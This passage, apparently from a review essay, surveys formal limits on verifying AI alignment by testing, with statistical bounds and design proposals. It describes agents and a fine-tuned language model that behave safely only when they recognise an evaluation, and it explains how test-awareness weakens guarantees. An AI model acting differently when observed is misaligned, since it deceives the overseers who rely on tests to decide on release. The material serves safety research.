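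Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can identify which of the two systems the evaluator has, because two systems that behave identically during the tests are equally likely to produce any given set of results. The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, but it is easy to satisfy when a system is flexible and the tests cover a small part of what it may encounter.

In his example, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid that contains lava. The evaluator tests agents on 1,000 layouts, all with blue guardrails around the bridge. One agent always avoids the lava. Another keeps to the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava. Both pass every test, but in deployment only half the layouts have guardrails. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation.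 It complied perfectly with those prompts, but its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied an evaluation.

A single layout without guardrails would expose the second agent, so the choice of tests matters. He gives a bound for this. Let $I$ be the information, in natural-logarithm units, that the agent's observations contain about whether it is in a test or in deployment. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any kind of action can differ between the two by at most

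$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

If $I$ is 0.0002, the difference is at most 0.02, so something that never happens in tests can happen at most 2% of the time in deployment. That rate would still be far too high for a catastrophic action. If the agent can always recognise a test, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Developers can therefore learn more from tests that are hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

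Santos-Grueiro says that his theorem is not a universal impossibility result and that tests remain informative. His standard of verification is also stricter than most developers need. He calls a hypothesis about a system verifiable only if no other hypothesis would produce the same test results. A developer could be satisfied without knowing exactly which system they have, as long as every system consistent with the evidence were safe. His argument still applies to that weaker standard if any of those systems is unsafe.

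In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) proves that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, general and tractable. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a general one covers every possible input, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. Any two of these properties can be achieved together. For example, checking every input to a system with finitely many inputs is sound and general but can take far too long, while checking a small, fixed set of inputs is quick but sound only for that set. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion partly through undecidability.

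These theorems are about whether an evaluator can certify that an agent is safe. The agent that always avoids the lava is safe, in the sense of the example, whether or not an evaluator can prove it, and the example needs this agent for the unsafe one to imitate. The theorem does not stop a developer from building the safe agent, and evidence of its safety might come from somewhere other than its behaviour. For example, if an inspector could establish that the agent's program never uses the colour blue, the guardrails would no longer be a worry. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem whether internal features of large neural networks can show robust alignment.

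But certification still matters, because a developer deciding whether to release a system has to rely on the available evidence. Building an aligned system doesn't make that decision easier if nobody can distinguish the system from a dangerous one.

### What a finite number of tests can guarantee

A weaker guarantee is available from ordinary statistics. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent test, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 10,000 tests, this probability is 5% when

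$$p=1-0.05^{1/10{,}000}\approx0.0003.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can bound the failure rate at about 0.03% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, there would have been a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For $n$ tests without a failure, the bound is approximately $3/n$.

This is compatible with the theorem about finite tests. There is a system that passes all 10,000 tests and fails elsewhere, but if the developer picks the tests at random after finalizing the system, it can't have been designed to pass those particular tests. A system that fails on 1% of inputs would pass all 10,000 with probability about $10^{-44}$.

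The guarantee depends on deployment resembling the tests. In the lava example, 1,000 successes bound the failure rate at about 0.3% for layouts with guardrails, but the shortcut-taking agent can still fail on up to half of the layouts in deployment. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) therefore limits each reliability certificate to a specific mix of tasks, set of model versions and way of connecting the agents. If any of these changes, the certificate no longer applies, so an upgrade requires new evidence.

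A rate of 0.03% may also be much too high. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days even at a rate of one in a billion. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take about three billion successes. Attackers also don't choose inputs at random. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore argues that alignment research has to bound the worst outcomes, and it treats the 0.1% of cases that fail as more informative than a score of 99.9%.

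### Limits as design rules

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) turns each impossibility result into a specification with three parts: a boundary that engineers can compute, the penalty for crossing it, and a rule for designing around it.

Guo claims to prove the result in the title, that a model's architecture sets a depth beyond which training cannot keep long chains of reasoning accurate. The measured depths ranged from 19 to 31 across 12 architectures, and Guo proposes handing longer computations to external tools. Another result is that diagnosing a system that retrieves documents in several stages requires at least as many independent measures as stages. Neither result is about human values, but the method could apply to some theorems that are. A designer can use Arrow's theorem, for example, to identify which conditions to reconsider,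 though not to calculate how much is lost by giving one up. A theorem with an unmeasurable boundary, such as the trilemma's $d$, is harder to use in this way.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) look for conditional but quantitative guarantees. As Großmann describes it, their proposal, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that bounds the risk of violating the specification. Developers don't have to prove that every imaginable system is safe, because they can choose one they are able to verify. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model. Suppose the verifier shows that, according to the model, the probability of harm is at most one in a million. If the model's probabilities can be wrong by up to one in a thousand, the real risk could be slightly more than one in a thousand. Engineers may be able to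 make that error small for a machine in a closed factory, but they have much less hope of doing so for a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

Others would settle for approximate alignment, which Großmann accepts for many applications but not as a general answer. Whether it is enough depends partly on whether someone can catch or reverse the system's failures. A shop that uses a model to approve refunds could add a second check for wrong approvals. If the model and the check each miss one problem in 100, together they might miss only one in 10,000. That calculation assumes their misses are independent. If both miss the same problems, the rate stays at one in 100. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that multiplying reliabilities like this can give unsafe estimates.

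### Whether the theorems can be added together

A lorry driver reaches a river at night. The bridge can't carry lorries, and the ferry runs only by day. Together, these facts mean the driver is stuck until morning, because both apply to the same lorry on the same night and there is no other way across. They don't show that the river is impassable, since a car could use the bridge and the lorry could take the morning ferry.

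Theorems about alignment combine into a general impossibility only if they concern the same system, target and circumstances and together cover every available approach. Mishra's claim concerns rules for combining many people's preferences, the reward-hacking theorem concerns proxies that rank policies differently from the true reward, and the bound on prompts concerns models with a persistent ill-behaved component. Mishra's claim doesn't apply to a developer who wants a model to follow one person's instructions, and the bound on prompts no longer applies if training removes the ill-behaved component. The reward-hacking theorem may still apply, but it guarantees only that some harmful change of policy exists.

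The kinds of impossibility also differ. Some requirements contradict each other, some problems lack the necessary evidence, and others take too much computing time. A list of such results is a good reason to expect difficulties in many places, but it doesn't establish that every system fails, because an approach that none of the results covers may still work.

A general impossibility would need a joint theorem showing that no system in one fixed class meets every requirement on one fixed list. Sahoo and colleagues' trilemma has this form but lacks a proof. Yao calls the five barriers interlocking but argues for most of them separately.

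Guo's thesis suggests how much work it takes to prove a joint theorem. It sorts its sixteen specifications into four areas, giving six possible pairs of areas. Guo reports a proof for one pair and obstructions that prevented a proof for another, and leaves the other four open.
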